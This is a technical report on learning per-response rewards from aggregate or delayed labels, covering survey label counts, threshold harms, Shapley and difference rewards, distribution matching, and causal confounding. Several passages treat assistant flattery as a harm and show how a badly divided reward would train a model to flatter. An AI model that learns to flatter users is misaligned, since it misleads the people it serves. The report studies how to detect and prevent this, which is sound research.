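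This reference's own rough calculation shows where $H^4$ comes from. A label that is 0 or $H$ with about equal probability has a standard deviation of $H/2$. To find the better of two actions at one step, the learner compares the average label of the $n/2$ episodes that contain one action with the average of the $n/2$ that contain the other. The standard error of this difference is $H/\sqrt{n}$. If the true difference $\Delta$ is no larger than the standard error, the learner can do little better than guess, which loses $\Delta/2$ per step on average. Over $H$ steps, the loss can reach about $H^2/(2\sqrt{n})$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4/(4\varepsilon^2)$ labels.

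The all-or-nothing labels cause part of the difficulty. If the label were the sum of the step rewards, each with independent noise of a fixed size, its standard deviation would grow only with $\sqrt{H}$. The same calculation would then give a number of labels proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

The label can also be a comparison between two episodes. Ren and Xie prove a similar bound for learners that are told only which of two episodes was better, as long as the probability of preferring one is a logistic function of the difference between their returns. The dependence on $H$ stays the same except for factors that depend on this function. Those factors can become large when the outcome of the comparison is almost always certain, because the learner then finds out which episode was better but hardly anything about how much better it was.

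### Learning from random bags

Responses to unrelated users form a bag rather than an episode, so the relevant research is on learning from label proportions, where a learner predicts the labels of single items from bag averages.

A model can predict bag averages very well and single items badly. Suppose its predictions for single items are wrong by 0.1 in either direction, at random. The mean squared error per item is 0.01. In a bag of 100 items, most of these errors cancel, and the squared error of the average is 0.0001. Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* that, for random bags of $k$ items, the squared error on single items is, with high probability, at most $16k$ times the squared error on the bags.

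Singh and colleagues note that some growth with bag size is unavoidable. Labels in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is informative only if the error on the bags is below $1/(16k)$, which is about two billionths for a bag of 30 million responses. The theorem also requires a number of bags that grows with $k^2$, so it has no practical use for population surveys.

The factor $k$ doesn't mean that larger bags require more labels. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, show that with random bags the error can depend on the number of bags alone. They begin with items whose label $y$ is 0 or 1. To evaluate a model, the learner needs to know how the labels vary together with some function $f$ of the model's predictions. It cannot multiply $y$ by $f$ for each item, since the single labels are missing. But it can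 multiply two numbers that it does have for each bag:

$$(\text{bag's average label} - \text{overall average}) \times (\text{bag's sum of } f - \text{expected sum})$$

When we expand this product, the terms that pair one item's label with another item's prediction average to zero because the items are independent. On average, this leaves only the covariance between an item's label and its own $f$, which the learner needs.

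Bag size has little effect on the noise in this estimate. Suppose half of all labels are 1. In bags of 100 items, the average label typically deviates from 0.5 by 0.05, and the sum of $f$ deviates from its mean by 10 times the standard deviation of $f$. In bags of 10,000 items, the average label deviates by 0.005 and the sum by 100 times the standard deviation, so the product of the two deviations is the same.

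With $m$ bags, the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or by about $1/m$ if the candidates include the ideal predictor. An earlier method for general losses had a bound of $\sqrt{k/m}$, which grows with the bag size $k$. Applebaum and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can do better than $1/m$ on some simple problems. A bag label therefore helps about as much as a label for one item, whatever the bag's size, which agrees with Javanmard and colleagues' formulas for linear models.

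The results for more than two classes matter for survey design. Suppose each user gives a whole number from 0 to 10. If the developer keeps the share of users at each score, the error bounds often don't depend on the number of possible scores. If it keeps only the average score, the bound grows with the square of the number of possible scores. Keeping all the shares requires no extra data and still doesn't link any answer to a user.

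### How many surveys would reveal one harmful trait?

The results on random bags assume that each bag's label is the exact average of the individual labels in it. A population survey also reflects holidays, news events and other influences that affect everybody at once. The following calculation, which is original to this report, includes them.

Suppose a share $p$ of responses have a certain trait, such as flattery, and that a response with the trait does $\delta$ more harm than one without it. Harm also varies between responses for other reasons, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ labels, each giving the mean harm of a bag of $N$ random responses. Each label also contains an error with standard deviation $\tau$ that the whole bag shares.

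By chance, some bags contain more flattery than others. The variance of this share from bag to bag is $p(1-p)/N$, and the noise in each label has a variance of $\sigma^2/N + \tau^2$. To estimate $\delta$, the developer fits a straight line that predicts a bag's label from its share of flattery. The squared standard error of the slope is the variance of the noise divided by $M$ times the variance of the shares:

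$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2/N + \tau^2}{M\, p(1-p)/N} = \frac{\sigma^2 + N\tau^2}{M\, p(1-p)}$$

Let $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and let the target be a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect. If there is no shared error, the developer needs

$$M = \frac{1}{0.25 \times 0.005^2} = 160{,}000$$

labels. At one survey a week, collecting them would take about 3,000 years.

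The formula does not include the number of responses per label because larger bags average away the differences in flattery at the same rate as the individual noise. With a million responses in a bag, the share of flattery typically differs from 50% by 0.05 percentage points, which changes the mean harm by 0.000005. Individual noise changes it by 0.001, or 200 times as much. With 100 responses in a bag, the share typically differs by 5 percentage points, which changes the mean harm by 0.0005, while individual noise changes it by 0.1, again 200 times as much.

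They do not average away the shared error. The last column below assumes $\tau = 0.01$, which is only 1% of the variation between individual responses.

| Responses per label ($N$) | Labels needed, no shared error | Labels needed, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 162,000 |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 16 million |
| 30,000,000 | 160,000 | 480 million |

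With this much shared error, including more responses in each survey average makes the labels less useful for finding $\delta$. The share of flattering responses becomes almost identical in every bag, and the remaining differences are too small to detect against the effects of holidays and news.

Even 160,000 labels would be a bare minimum, because if the true effect is exactly two standard errors, the estimate will fall short of that threshold about half the time and the developer will miss the effect. A developer who doesn't know which trait to suspect might test 1,000 of them. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 45 harmless traits would look harmful or beneficial by chance. Avoiding almost all such errors requires a threshold of about four standard errors. The developer would then need about 660,000 labels for an effect of 0.01 to reach the threshold on average.

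The number of labels also depends on how common the trait is. If only one response in a thousand has it, the number rises to 40 million. Larger effects require far fewer labels, because the number is inversely proportional to $\delta^2$. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 labels and an effect of 1 requires 16, again assuming no shared error. But the harms that appear only in aggregate are mostly small, because an effect of 1 is as large as all the other variation between responses, and someone reading single conversations would have a good chance of noticing it.

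Separate labels for each user would help. Suppose a label gives the mean harm of one user's 30 responses, and the user's own circumstances add an error of $\tau = 0.5$. The numerator of the formula is then $1 + 30 \times 0.25 = 8.5$, and the developer needs 1.36 million labels. If all one million users answered every month, that would take about six weeks. If 10,000 users answered each month, it would take 11 years. Repeated answers from the same people would provide less information, unless the developer corrected for what stays the same about them.

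All these figures assume that the share of flattery varies only by chance. A developer who deliberately varied it between groups of users would need far fewer labels.

### One unknown or many

Ren and Xie's bound grows steeply with the length of an episode, but without shared error, the number of labels needed in the flattery example doesn't depend on $N$. The two cases differ in the number of unknowns. Every response in the flattery example has the same two possible contributions to harm, so each label provides information about the same $\delta$. In Ren and Xie's hard case, each step has its own unknown best action, so an episode of 1,000 steps has 1,000 unknowns. The learner has to find nearly all of them from labels in which the effect of any single step is tiny compared with the noise.

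A reward model for a chat assistant would fall in between, because it generalises from one response to similar ones. The number of labels it needs depends on how many separate things it has to learn from them. The bound of Jia and colleagues represents this with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. Choosing among a billion candidates multiplies the number of labels by only about 21. For a network with a million adjustable parameters of 16 bits each, the same term is about 11 million. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than this suggests, so the larger figure is a poor forecast, but it shows why a developer with few labels would want to fit few parameters.

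One way to do that is to have an existing language model rate each response for a handful of traits, such as flattery or discouraging contact with friends, and to learn only the weight of each trait from the surveys. This leaves fewer unknowns, but the developer still has to estimate each weight as in the flattery example. The estimate of 160,000 labels in that example already assumes that the developer suspects the right trait and recognises it in every response without error, and that the trait's effect on users stays the same during the 3,000 years it takes to collect the labels.

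## What if the harm is not a sum of separate contributions?

When a harm isn't a sum of separate contributions, rewards that add up to the total harm usually don't match how much each response changed it. A developer can still train the policy in the right direction, but has to recompute the rewards as the policy changes. In the worst case, each additional response in an episode doubles the number of labels needed.

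### Why harms may not add up

Some harms occur only past a threshold. A user with a worrying symptom might ignore one reassuring answer and cancel a doctor's appointment only after the third. Other harms saturate. If a user already believes that a weak business plan is excellent, a tenth compliment does little further harm. In both cases, the harm done by one response depends on the other responses the user received.

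A harm can also lie in the distribution of responses. Suppose a school sets an essay on whether cities should ban cars, and an assistant suggests the same defensible opinion to every pupil. Each essay may be good, but the class no longer presents a range of opinions. This could well happen with current models. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites several studies in which post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) made outputs less varied.

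### A harm with a threshold

Suppose a user receives five responses and suffers a harm of 100 if at least three of them are flattering. We count harm as a positive number, so the rewards in training would have the opposite sign.

If exactly three responses flatter, an equal split gives each 33.3. But each has a difference reward of 100, because replacing any one of them with a plain answer would prevent the whole harm. If four flatter, each has a difference reward of 0, because the other three would still cause the harm.

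The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total differently. We add the responses one at a time in random order, and a response's Shapley value is the average change in harm when it is added. With four flattering responses, the harm of 100 occurs when the third of them is added. Each has a one-in-four chance of being third, so its Shapley value is 25.

| Flattering responses | Total harm | Shapley value of each | Difference reward of each | Sum of difference rewards |
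|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the total, so they suit a developer who wants to account for all of the harm. Difference rewards add up to 300 or to nothing. When the harm saturates, they add up to less than the total. If the first flattering response caused 10 units of harm, the second 5 and the third 2.5, the total would be 17.5. Removing any one of the three would reduce the harm by only 2.5, so the difference rewards would add up to 7.5.

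Difference rewards serve another purpose, giving each decision the right incentive. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed them around 2000 for groups of learning agents. They called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The outcome with the default action doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, so if only that agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the shared outcome.

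Shapley values lack this property. Suppose each flattering answer also earns approval worth 40 points, and exactly three answers flatter. Making one of them plain would lose 40 points of approval but prevent a harm of 100. If training scored that answer by its approval minus its Shapley value, flattery would earn 6.7 points and a plain answer 0, so the model would learn to flatter. With the difference reward, flattery would earn −60.

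Difference rewards fail in another way when four answers are flattering. No single change would reduce the harm, so every difference reward is 0, even though changing two answers would prevent the harm completely.

### What a sum learns from a threshold

This is less of a problem for a language model, because one policy writes all five answers. Training changes the probability $p$ that an answer flatters, but the number of flattering answers still varies by chance, so the relevant quantity is the difference reward averaged over the possible numbers. The following calculation is this reference's own.

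If the answers flatter independently, one answer makes the difference exactly when two of the other four flatter. The average difference reward is therefore

$$100 \times 6p^2(1-p)^2$$

| Probability of flattery | Expected harm | Average difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| 0.9 | 99.1 | 4.9 |

A small increase in $p$ affects all five answers, so it raises the expected harm by five times the average difference reward times the increase. The incentive is always to flatter less, though it is weak at both ends of the table and strongest in the middle.

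Least-squares decomposition learns the same incentive, even though it wrongly treats the harm as a sum. With $p = 0.5$ and unlimited labels, the best fit assigns a harm of 28.75 to each flattering answer and −8.75 to each plain one. The gap is 37.5, exactly the average difference reward. The fit predicts total harm poorly, giving −43.75 for five plain answers and 143.75 for five flattering ones, but the policy learns from the gap, which is correct.

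The match depends on the answers varying independently, and it holds only for the policy that produced the data. If the developer collected labels while the assistant flattered in one answer out of ten, the gap would be 4.9. If the developer then kept this reward and added another that favours flattery, such as users' approval, the fixed reward would underestimate the harm of flattery by a factor of almost eight as flattery became more common. To correct this, the developer would need new labels after each large change in the policy.

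If a harm depends on a threshold for the whole population, the labels may contain nothing to learn from. Suppose the harm begins once more than 12% of a million responses flatter, and the assistant currently flatters in 10%. By chance, this share varies by only about 0.03 percentage points between bags, so every label is zero and there would be no warning before the harm began. If each user has a separate threshold, however, the average harm rises smoothly with $p$, as in the table.

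### Reward models without the usual sum

A reward model can represent a threshold if its score for each response also depends on the other responses. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, built such a model for episodes divided into bags of successive steps. Each bag has one reward, which need not be a sum of separate contributions from its steps. The model, a Transformer, takes the whole bag as input and assigns each step a reward that can depend on the steps before and after it. They trained the model to make these rewards add up to the bag's reward and to predict the next state.

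Tang and colleagues prove that redistributing a bag's reward over its steps leaves the best policies unchanged if the total stays the same. Under this theorem, a developer could divide the harm of 100 equally, by Shapley values, or by assigning it all to the last response. But the theorem assumes an agent that maximises the sum of all its rewards. If training scores each answer only by its own reward, as RLHF usually does, the division can change which policies are best, as the example with approval showed.

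They tested the model on simulated robots, with six runs per task. In the first four rows below, the reward of a bag was the sum of its step rewards. The bags were 100 to 200 steps long and could overlap or leave gaps. In the last two rows, the agent received a reward of 1 at the end if it had completed the task and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Uniform redistribution (IRCR) | Randomized return decomposition | Transformer on bags |
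|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Hopper | 3,296 | 1,102 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,158 | 4,199 | 10,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |
| Ball in cup | 773 | 666 | 972 |
| Reacher | 585 | 347 | 736 |

The Transformer had the best average in every row. In the last two tasks it also beat a method designed for rare rewards, which scored 848 and 664. The gap in Reacher, though, is small compared with the variation between runs. Tang and colleagues report that their method also did better than the others with more complex bag rewards. It takes longer to train, mainly because the program repeatedly recalculates the rewards of stored steps.

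In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement that the step rewards add up to the label. Their model predicts the label as a weighted sum:

$$\hat R = \sum_t w_t \, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole sequence. The weights average 1, so equal weights give an ordinary sum of the rewards. Tang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people give remarkable moments disproportionate weight when they judge an experience. A user who fills in a questionnaire about a month with an assistant may likewise remember only one or two conversations.

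They tested three labels on five simulated control tasks. The first added up the squares of the step rewards (keeping their signs), the second squared the sum, and the third gave most of the weight to the highest rewards. If three steps earned 0, 0 and 1, the third label would be about 2.7, because the last step would have a weight of 2.7 and the others 0.14 each.

Across delays of 5 to 500 steps, the weighted model did better than most of the six comparison methods, which included randomized return decomposition and the Transformer on bags. Methods that assume an ordinary sum did much worse than they normally do. When the label was a sum, the weighted model performed about as well as the best of them. Its weights were also sensible, staying near 1 for ordinary sums and peaking in the third test at the steps with the highest true rewards.

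Each result with the three unusual labels comes from only three runs. The labels were also easier to learn from than a threshold harm. The two labels based on squares rise with any increase in a step reward, however small, whereas a threshold harm stays the same until enough responses change. Even with the longest delay, a million training steps produced 2,000 labels.

### When labels reveal almost nothing about the steps

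Ren and Xie give a hard case for labels that aren't sums. Each of $H$ steps offers two actions, only one of which succeeds, and the label is 1 only if every step succeeds. The old policy chose at random, so on average one stored episode in $2^H$ is a success. All other episodes have the label 0, however many mistakes they contain.

They prove that after $n$ stored episodes, any learner can still fall short of the best policy, in expectation, by at least

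$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\Big)$$

The best policy always succeeds, so its value is 1. To guarantee a policy within 1/8 of that value, a learner needs more than $2^{H-2}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. For 30 steps, that is about 268 million episodes. If the harm were a sum of contributions from each step, the number of episodes needed would grow only polynomially with $H$. If the learner could see whether each step had succeeded, one episode would be enough, because a failed action would show that the other action was right.

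The assistant's label would have this form if a user's treatment went well only when every answer about it was correct. The hard case is difficult because the old policy rarely succeeds. If the old policy answered correctly 99% of the time, 74% of users with 30 answers would have a good outcome, and the failures would be informative. The case is also difficult because each step has its own unknown, whereas the five answers in the flattery example share one.

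Ren and Xie define two coefficients to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. One of them, the reward process coefficient, measures how much information is lost when the step rewards are combined into one label. For any two candidate reward functions, their squared difference on single steps can be divided by their squared difference in predicted labels, and the coefficient is the largest such ratio. A large value means that very different step rewards can predict almost the same labels. The number of labels needed to recover the step rewards can grow in proportion to the coefficient, which is at least 16 billion in the hard case with 30 steps.

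This loss can be total. If a label records only the highest reward in an episode, and the last step always earns the most, the label always equals the last reward and contains no information about the earlier steps. A survey would have the same defect if users judged a month by its worst conversation and that conversation was always of the same kind.

Many planning algorithms choose an action by combining its immediate reward with the expected value of everything that follows. The Bellman inverse coefficient measures how much this can hide differences in the immediate reward. With sums, a reward that is higher by 1 raises the combined value by 1, so the coefficient equals 1. With all-success labels, the algorithm multiplies the step's reward by the chance that all later steps succeed. If that chance is one in a million, even the difference between success and failure at the current step almost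 disappears. The coefficient is at most $1/v^2$ if the chance never falls below $v$.

Ren and Xie prove that when both coefficients are moderate, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with $H$. Their method requires the developer to know the rule that combines the step rewards, but for most harms to users, nobody knows it. The rule must also meet several conditions, including that an episode's return depends linearly on the return from its remaining steps. This condition excludes labels that record a maximum.

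### Harm as a function of the output distribution

The loss of variety among the school essays is easier to handle in one respect, because a developer can write it as a function $F$ of the probabilities $\pi(x)$ with which the model gives each opinion $x$. If $F$ is smooth, its derivatives can serve as per-response rewards.

To see why, let $\theta$ be one adjustable number in the model. By the chain rule, a small change in $\theta$ changes the harm at the rate

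$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = \sum_x \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(x)} \, \frac{\partial \pi(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

With an ordinary reward $r(x)$, the average reward is $\sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x)$, and its rate of change has the same form as that of $F$, with $r(x)$ in place of $\partial F / \partial \pi(x)$. A standard algorithm can therefore use $-\partial F / \partial \pi(x)$ as the reward for giving opinion $x$. In 2020, Junyu Zhang, Alec Koppel and colleagues developed a training method for objectives of this kind, which they called general utilities. Their $F$ can depend on how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, so the approach also covers conversations with several turns.

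Suppose that there are two defensible opinions on banning cars, and the assistant suggests A to 80% of pupils and B to 20%. We can measure sameness by the chance that two randomly chosen pupils receive the same opinion:

$$F = \pi(A)^2 + \pi(B)^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

The derivatives are $2\pi(A) = 1.6$ and $2\pi(B) = 0.4$, so the rewards are −1.6 for A and −0.4 for B. Training will make B more common. At 70% A and 30% B, $F$ is 0.58 and the rewards become −1.4 and −0.6. At 50% each, $F$ reaches its minimum of 0.5 and both rewards are −1, so training no longer favors either one.

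If the developer kept the original rewards of −1.6 and −0.4, training would continue until the assistant always suggested B. Every pupil would then receive the same opinion, and $F$ would be 1, higher than at the start. The rewards are right only for small changes from the current distribution, so the program has to recompute them during training.

These rewards don't add up to the harm either. The derivatives average 1.36 when weighted by how often the model gives each opinion, which is twice the value of $F$. But they agree with the difference rewards. In a population of a million, replacing one answer A with B lowers $F$ by about 1.2 millionths, and the two derivatives differ by 1.2.

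If the developer can define the harm in terms of what the model writes, the program can calculate it from the responses, and this approach needs no survey. If the concern is what pupils believe afterwards, someone has to measure how the suggestions affect their beliefs. Someone also has to decide where variety is desirable, since an assistant should, for example, give every patient the same correct dose of a drug.

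### Training a model to match a distribution

Arabi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that should sample from a stated distribution. They asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, although it could correctly describe the stated distribution in most of their tests.

The training uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If every response in a group received the same score, based on how closely the group's mix of answers matched the target, the subtraction would reduce every score to zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

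To get round this, they split 256 responses into four groups of 64, scored each group, and subtracted the average of the four scores from each. The score was minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares. This shared reward is biased, because a small group rarely matches the target exactly even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

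A shared reward can favour a model that never expresses a minority opinion over one that expresses it at the correct rate. Suppose 10% of answers should express the opinion, and each group contains two answers. A correct model produces no minority answer in 81% of groups (a distance of 0.1 from the target), one in 18% (0.4) and two in 1% (0.9), for an average distance of 0.162. A model that never expresses the opinion always has a distance of 0.1, so it scores better. Arabi and colleagues prove that, for some targets, the shared reward favours a model that never gives any answer whose target share is below one divided by the group size. With groups of 64, that threshold is about 1.6%, so a developer who used such a reward to protect rare opinions might eliminate them.

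The "witness advantage" instead gives each response a reward based on its own answer:

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target share of the answer in response $i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. Suppose the target is 50% for each opinion, and a group of ten contains eight A's and two B's. Each A matches seven of the other nine responses, so its reward is $2(0.5 - 7/9) = -0.56$. Each B matches one of the other nine, so its reward is $2(0.5 - 1/9) = 0.78$.

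On average, these rewards move the model in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of $(\pi(x) - q(x))^2$ over all answers. For two opinions with equal targets, that sum is $F - 0.5$. The witness advantage therefore estimates the derivative rewards from the essay example, apart from a constant that is the same for both opinions.

The count leaves out response $i$ because including it would make the reward push the model towards fewer different answers. Subtracting the group average in GRPO has a similar effect, but with groups of 64 it moves the best distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

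On 64 training targets, the shared reward left the median distance at its starting value of 0.55, while the witness advantage lowered it to 0.13. The two rewards gave closer results on types of distribution absent from training. There the witness advantage reduced the median error from 0.59 to 0.38, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would have by chance.

Arabi and colleagues also tested a reward based only on whether an answer was too common or too rare, not on the size of the mismatch. It worked about as well as the witness advantage on most targets, but failed on those with many rare answers, where its median distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage.

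In a test closer to the essay example, they trained the model on draws from urns and on the distributions of people's answers to opinion questions in different countries. Over three runs, training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.1 percentage points.

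The prompts in these opinion tests stated the target distribution and allowed at most six answers, so a program could easily count them. Applying the method to free-text advice would require a measure of which responses express similar opinions, which Arabi and colleagues suggest as a next step. The method gets its labels immediately, by sampling the same prompt 64 times. It could make an assistant's responses more varied, but for a harm that appears only in later surveys, a developer would first have to learn how the harm depends on the distribution of responses.

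## Can redistribution tell causes from correlates?

Return decomposition on its own can't distinguish a response that causes harm from one that only accompanies it. Several newer methods are designed to assign credit causally, but none reliably corrects for causes that are missing from the data. A developer can avoid this problem by varying the assistant's behaviour between randomly chosen groups of users. For a single trait, such an experiment could reduce the number of labels needed from 16 million to about 16.

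### How harmless answers get the blame

Return decomposition fits a model to predict the return. An answer that regularly comes before a bad outcome improves the prediction, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. Selvakumar's *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) calls RUDDER a statistical solution because it approximates causal structure without identifying it.

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's users are lonely. They ask for comfort more often, so 10 of the 30 answers each of them receives in a month are comforting, compared with 2 of 30 for everyone else. Over the month, reliance on the assistant rises by 0.5 points among lonely users and by 0.1 among the others. Suppose also that the answers cause none of this rise, and that loneliness alone brings people back to the app.

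The developer knows each user's answers and rise in reliance, but not who is lonely. Least-squares decomposition then looks for a harm $c$ per comforting answer and a harm $p$ per plain answer that fit both kinds of user:

$$10c + 20p = 0.5 \qquad 2c + 28p = 0.1$$

The solution $c = 0.05$, $p = 0$ fits the data perfectly, although the true value of $c$ is zero. Loneliness is a confounder because it affects both the answers a user receives and the outcome.

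Population averages have the same problem. If the share of lonely users rises from 20% in June to 30% in December, the average user receives 4.4 comforting answers instead of 3.6, and average reliance rises by 0.22 points instead of 0.18. Dividing the extra 0.04 points by the extra 0.8 answers again gives 0.05 points per answer.

More labels would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The same data could even come from an assistant whose comfort helps. If each comforting answer lowered reliance by 0.01 points, and reliance would otherwise have risen by 0.6 points among lonely users and 0.12 among others, the developer would see exactly the same numbers. The possibilities differ only in what would happen if the assistant stopped comforting people:

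| What is true of comforting answers | Average rise with comfort | Average rise without comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.05 points, as the decomposition implies | 0.18 | 0 |
| They have no effect | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Each removes 0.01 points | 0.18 | 0.216 |

Requiring the rewards to add up to the return contributes to the error. If loneliness caused the whole rise, every answer should receive zero, but the fit has to assign the 0.5 points to the answers. A developer who measured loneliness at the start of the month could add a separate term for it. But if every lonely user received exactly 10 comforting answers, the data still wouldn't determine $c$. The developer also needs some lonely users who received more comforting answers than others, for reasons unrelated to their reliance.

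Even when an answer causes the harm, a model trained to predict that harm may assign the credit to something else. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a problem called explaining away, in which a model predicts the return from later states and misses the earlier actions that caused it. For example, a message in the last week of the month such as "I don't really talk to anyone else now" would predict dependence very well, so the model's predictions would improve little if it also used the answers that led to it.

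### When the comparison is fair

In some settings, a prediction gives the causal effect. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) shows that, under a condition called action sufficiency, an ordinary conditional probability gives the probable result of choosing a different action. Action sufficiency means, roughly, that nothing unobserved influences both the action and its result.

A language model comes close to meeting this condition. It samples its response from $\pi(y \mid x)$, which depends only on the text $x$ (including any stored memories and settings). If two users have the same $x$, only chance determines which of them receives a comforting answer, even if one is lonelier, so it is fair to compare what happens to them afterwards.

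The confounding arises when a reward model compares answers to different prompts. If its only input is whether an answer was comforting, it in effect compares lonely users with everyone else. If the prompt is also an input, the model could, in principle, attribute the harm to the kind of person who writes such a prompt, and learn the correct difference between two answers to it. Training needs only that difference, since the assistant controls only its answers.

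Two users rarely send the same text, so the reward model has to generalise from similar messages. The prompt also often determines what kind of answer follows. Suppose the assistant comforts people in 98% of its answers to messages that ask for comfort, and in 2% of its other answers. Once we know the message, the trait's remaining variance is $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$, compared with 0.25 for a trait that appears in half of all answers at random. A fair comparison would then need about 13 times as many labels as the random-bag calculation, which already required an infeasible number.

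### Credit in hindsight

Some methods start from an outcome and work backwards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how likely an action was before anyone knew the outcome with how likely it looks afterwards. In the notation of a later paper, the contribution of action $a$ in state $s$ to an outcome $u$ is

$$w(s, a, u) = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

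If the agent chooses an action 10% of the time, but chose it in 15% of the cases that ended in $u$, then $w = 0.5$. By Bayes' rule, $u is 50% more likely after that action than on average. An action that makes no difference has $w = 0$. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) explains that this turns credit assignment into ordinary supervised learning, since a network only has to predict the action from the present state and a later one.

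Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on small diagnostic tasks, with 100 runs of each. In one task, the first decision matters most, even though it is furthest from the reward. A method that gives more credit to recent actions would therefore give that decision too little.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identifies a serious flaw in using later states as outcomes, which is that a later state often records what the agent did. If the state contains the whole conversation so far, for example, then $P(a \mid s, u) = 1$ for every answer the assistant gave. Each answer then appears essential for reaching that state, and the method becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits every action with all the reward that follows it.

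Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) defines the outcome $u$ as either the reward or features of the object that gave it. It estimates whether the agent would still have received this reward after a different action. The test was a corridor where the agent must pick up a key in the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and finally opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door, agents trained with COCOA learned to fetch the key in fewer episodes than those trained with the other methods. Hindsight credit assignment did little better than REINFORCE because it also credited picking up the key for the apple rewards.

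COCOA works well here partly because the agent sees the apples and the treasure as separate rewards. When Meulemans and colleagues used the total return as the outcome instead, performance was much worse. The return mixes all the rewards together, so random variation in the apples obscured the effect of the key. A monthly survey also mixes many effects together, so it can obscure the effect of any one action in the same way.

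COCOA also depends on a complete state. Meulemans and colleagues show that $w$ measures a causal effect because the state satisfies the backdoor criterion, meaning it accounts for every other reason an action and an outcome might occur together. In the corridor, the state contains everything relevant, but chat logs may omit relevant facts such as which users are lonely.

Suppose that 40% of lonely users and 5% of the others become dependent on the assistant, whatever it answers, which comes to 12% of all users. Comforting answers also make up 12% of all answers. Two thirds of the users who become dependent are lonely, so 24.4% of the answers to users who become dependent are comforting. If the state leaves out loneliness, $w = 0.244/0.12 - 1 = 1.04$, and comfort seems to double the risk. If the state includes it, a third of the answers to lonely users are comforting whether or not those users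 become dependent, so $w = 0$.

A related approach estimates what would have happened under another action with everything else unchanged. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses information from later in the episode to estimate how much of the result was luck, and subtracts it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the summary of this later information has to be independent of the action once we know the state. The method could therefore remove the effect of a bleak December that affected everybody alike, which makes estimates less noisy. But it can't remove the effect of hidden loneliness, because lonely users receive more comforting answers, so a summary that reflected loneliness would no longer be independent of the action.

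### Learning the causes or asking a language model

Generative return decomposition (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*) tries to learn the causal structure along with the rewards. It represents each state and action as a list of variables, and learns which variables influence a step's reward and which influence the next state. It calculates each step's reward from the relevant variables only, and trains the policy on a reduced set of variables.

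The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. In Ant, a four-legged robot, only the first 28 of the state's 111 dimensions are used, so ignoring the rest helps. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given enough data and certain assumptions, their method can recover the hidden step rewards and the causal structure from the states, actions and returns.

One of these assumptions is that the recorded states and actions determine the probabilities of what comes next. Unrecorded loneliness violates this assumption, and the method can't add the missing variable, although it can discard recorded variables that don't matter. Another assumption, called faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel exactly. If comforting answers made users more reliant on the assistant but also encouraged them to see friends, which reduced their reliance by the same amount, the data would show no connection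 between comforting answers and reliance.

Selvakumar tests for causal influence more directly. A program counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, and treats a part as controlled by the agent only if the rates differ between actions by more than chance would explain. In a simple watch-repair task, where the first decision determines a return that arrives 50 steps later, the agent needed an average of 1,532 episodes to choose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 with RUDDER. The program found the correct causal structure in all 20 runs. But the test requires a small, fully observable state. Selvakumar considers it intractable for language-model agents, and for them instead gives credit to the tool calls that change something.

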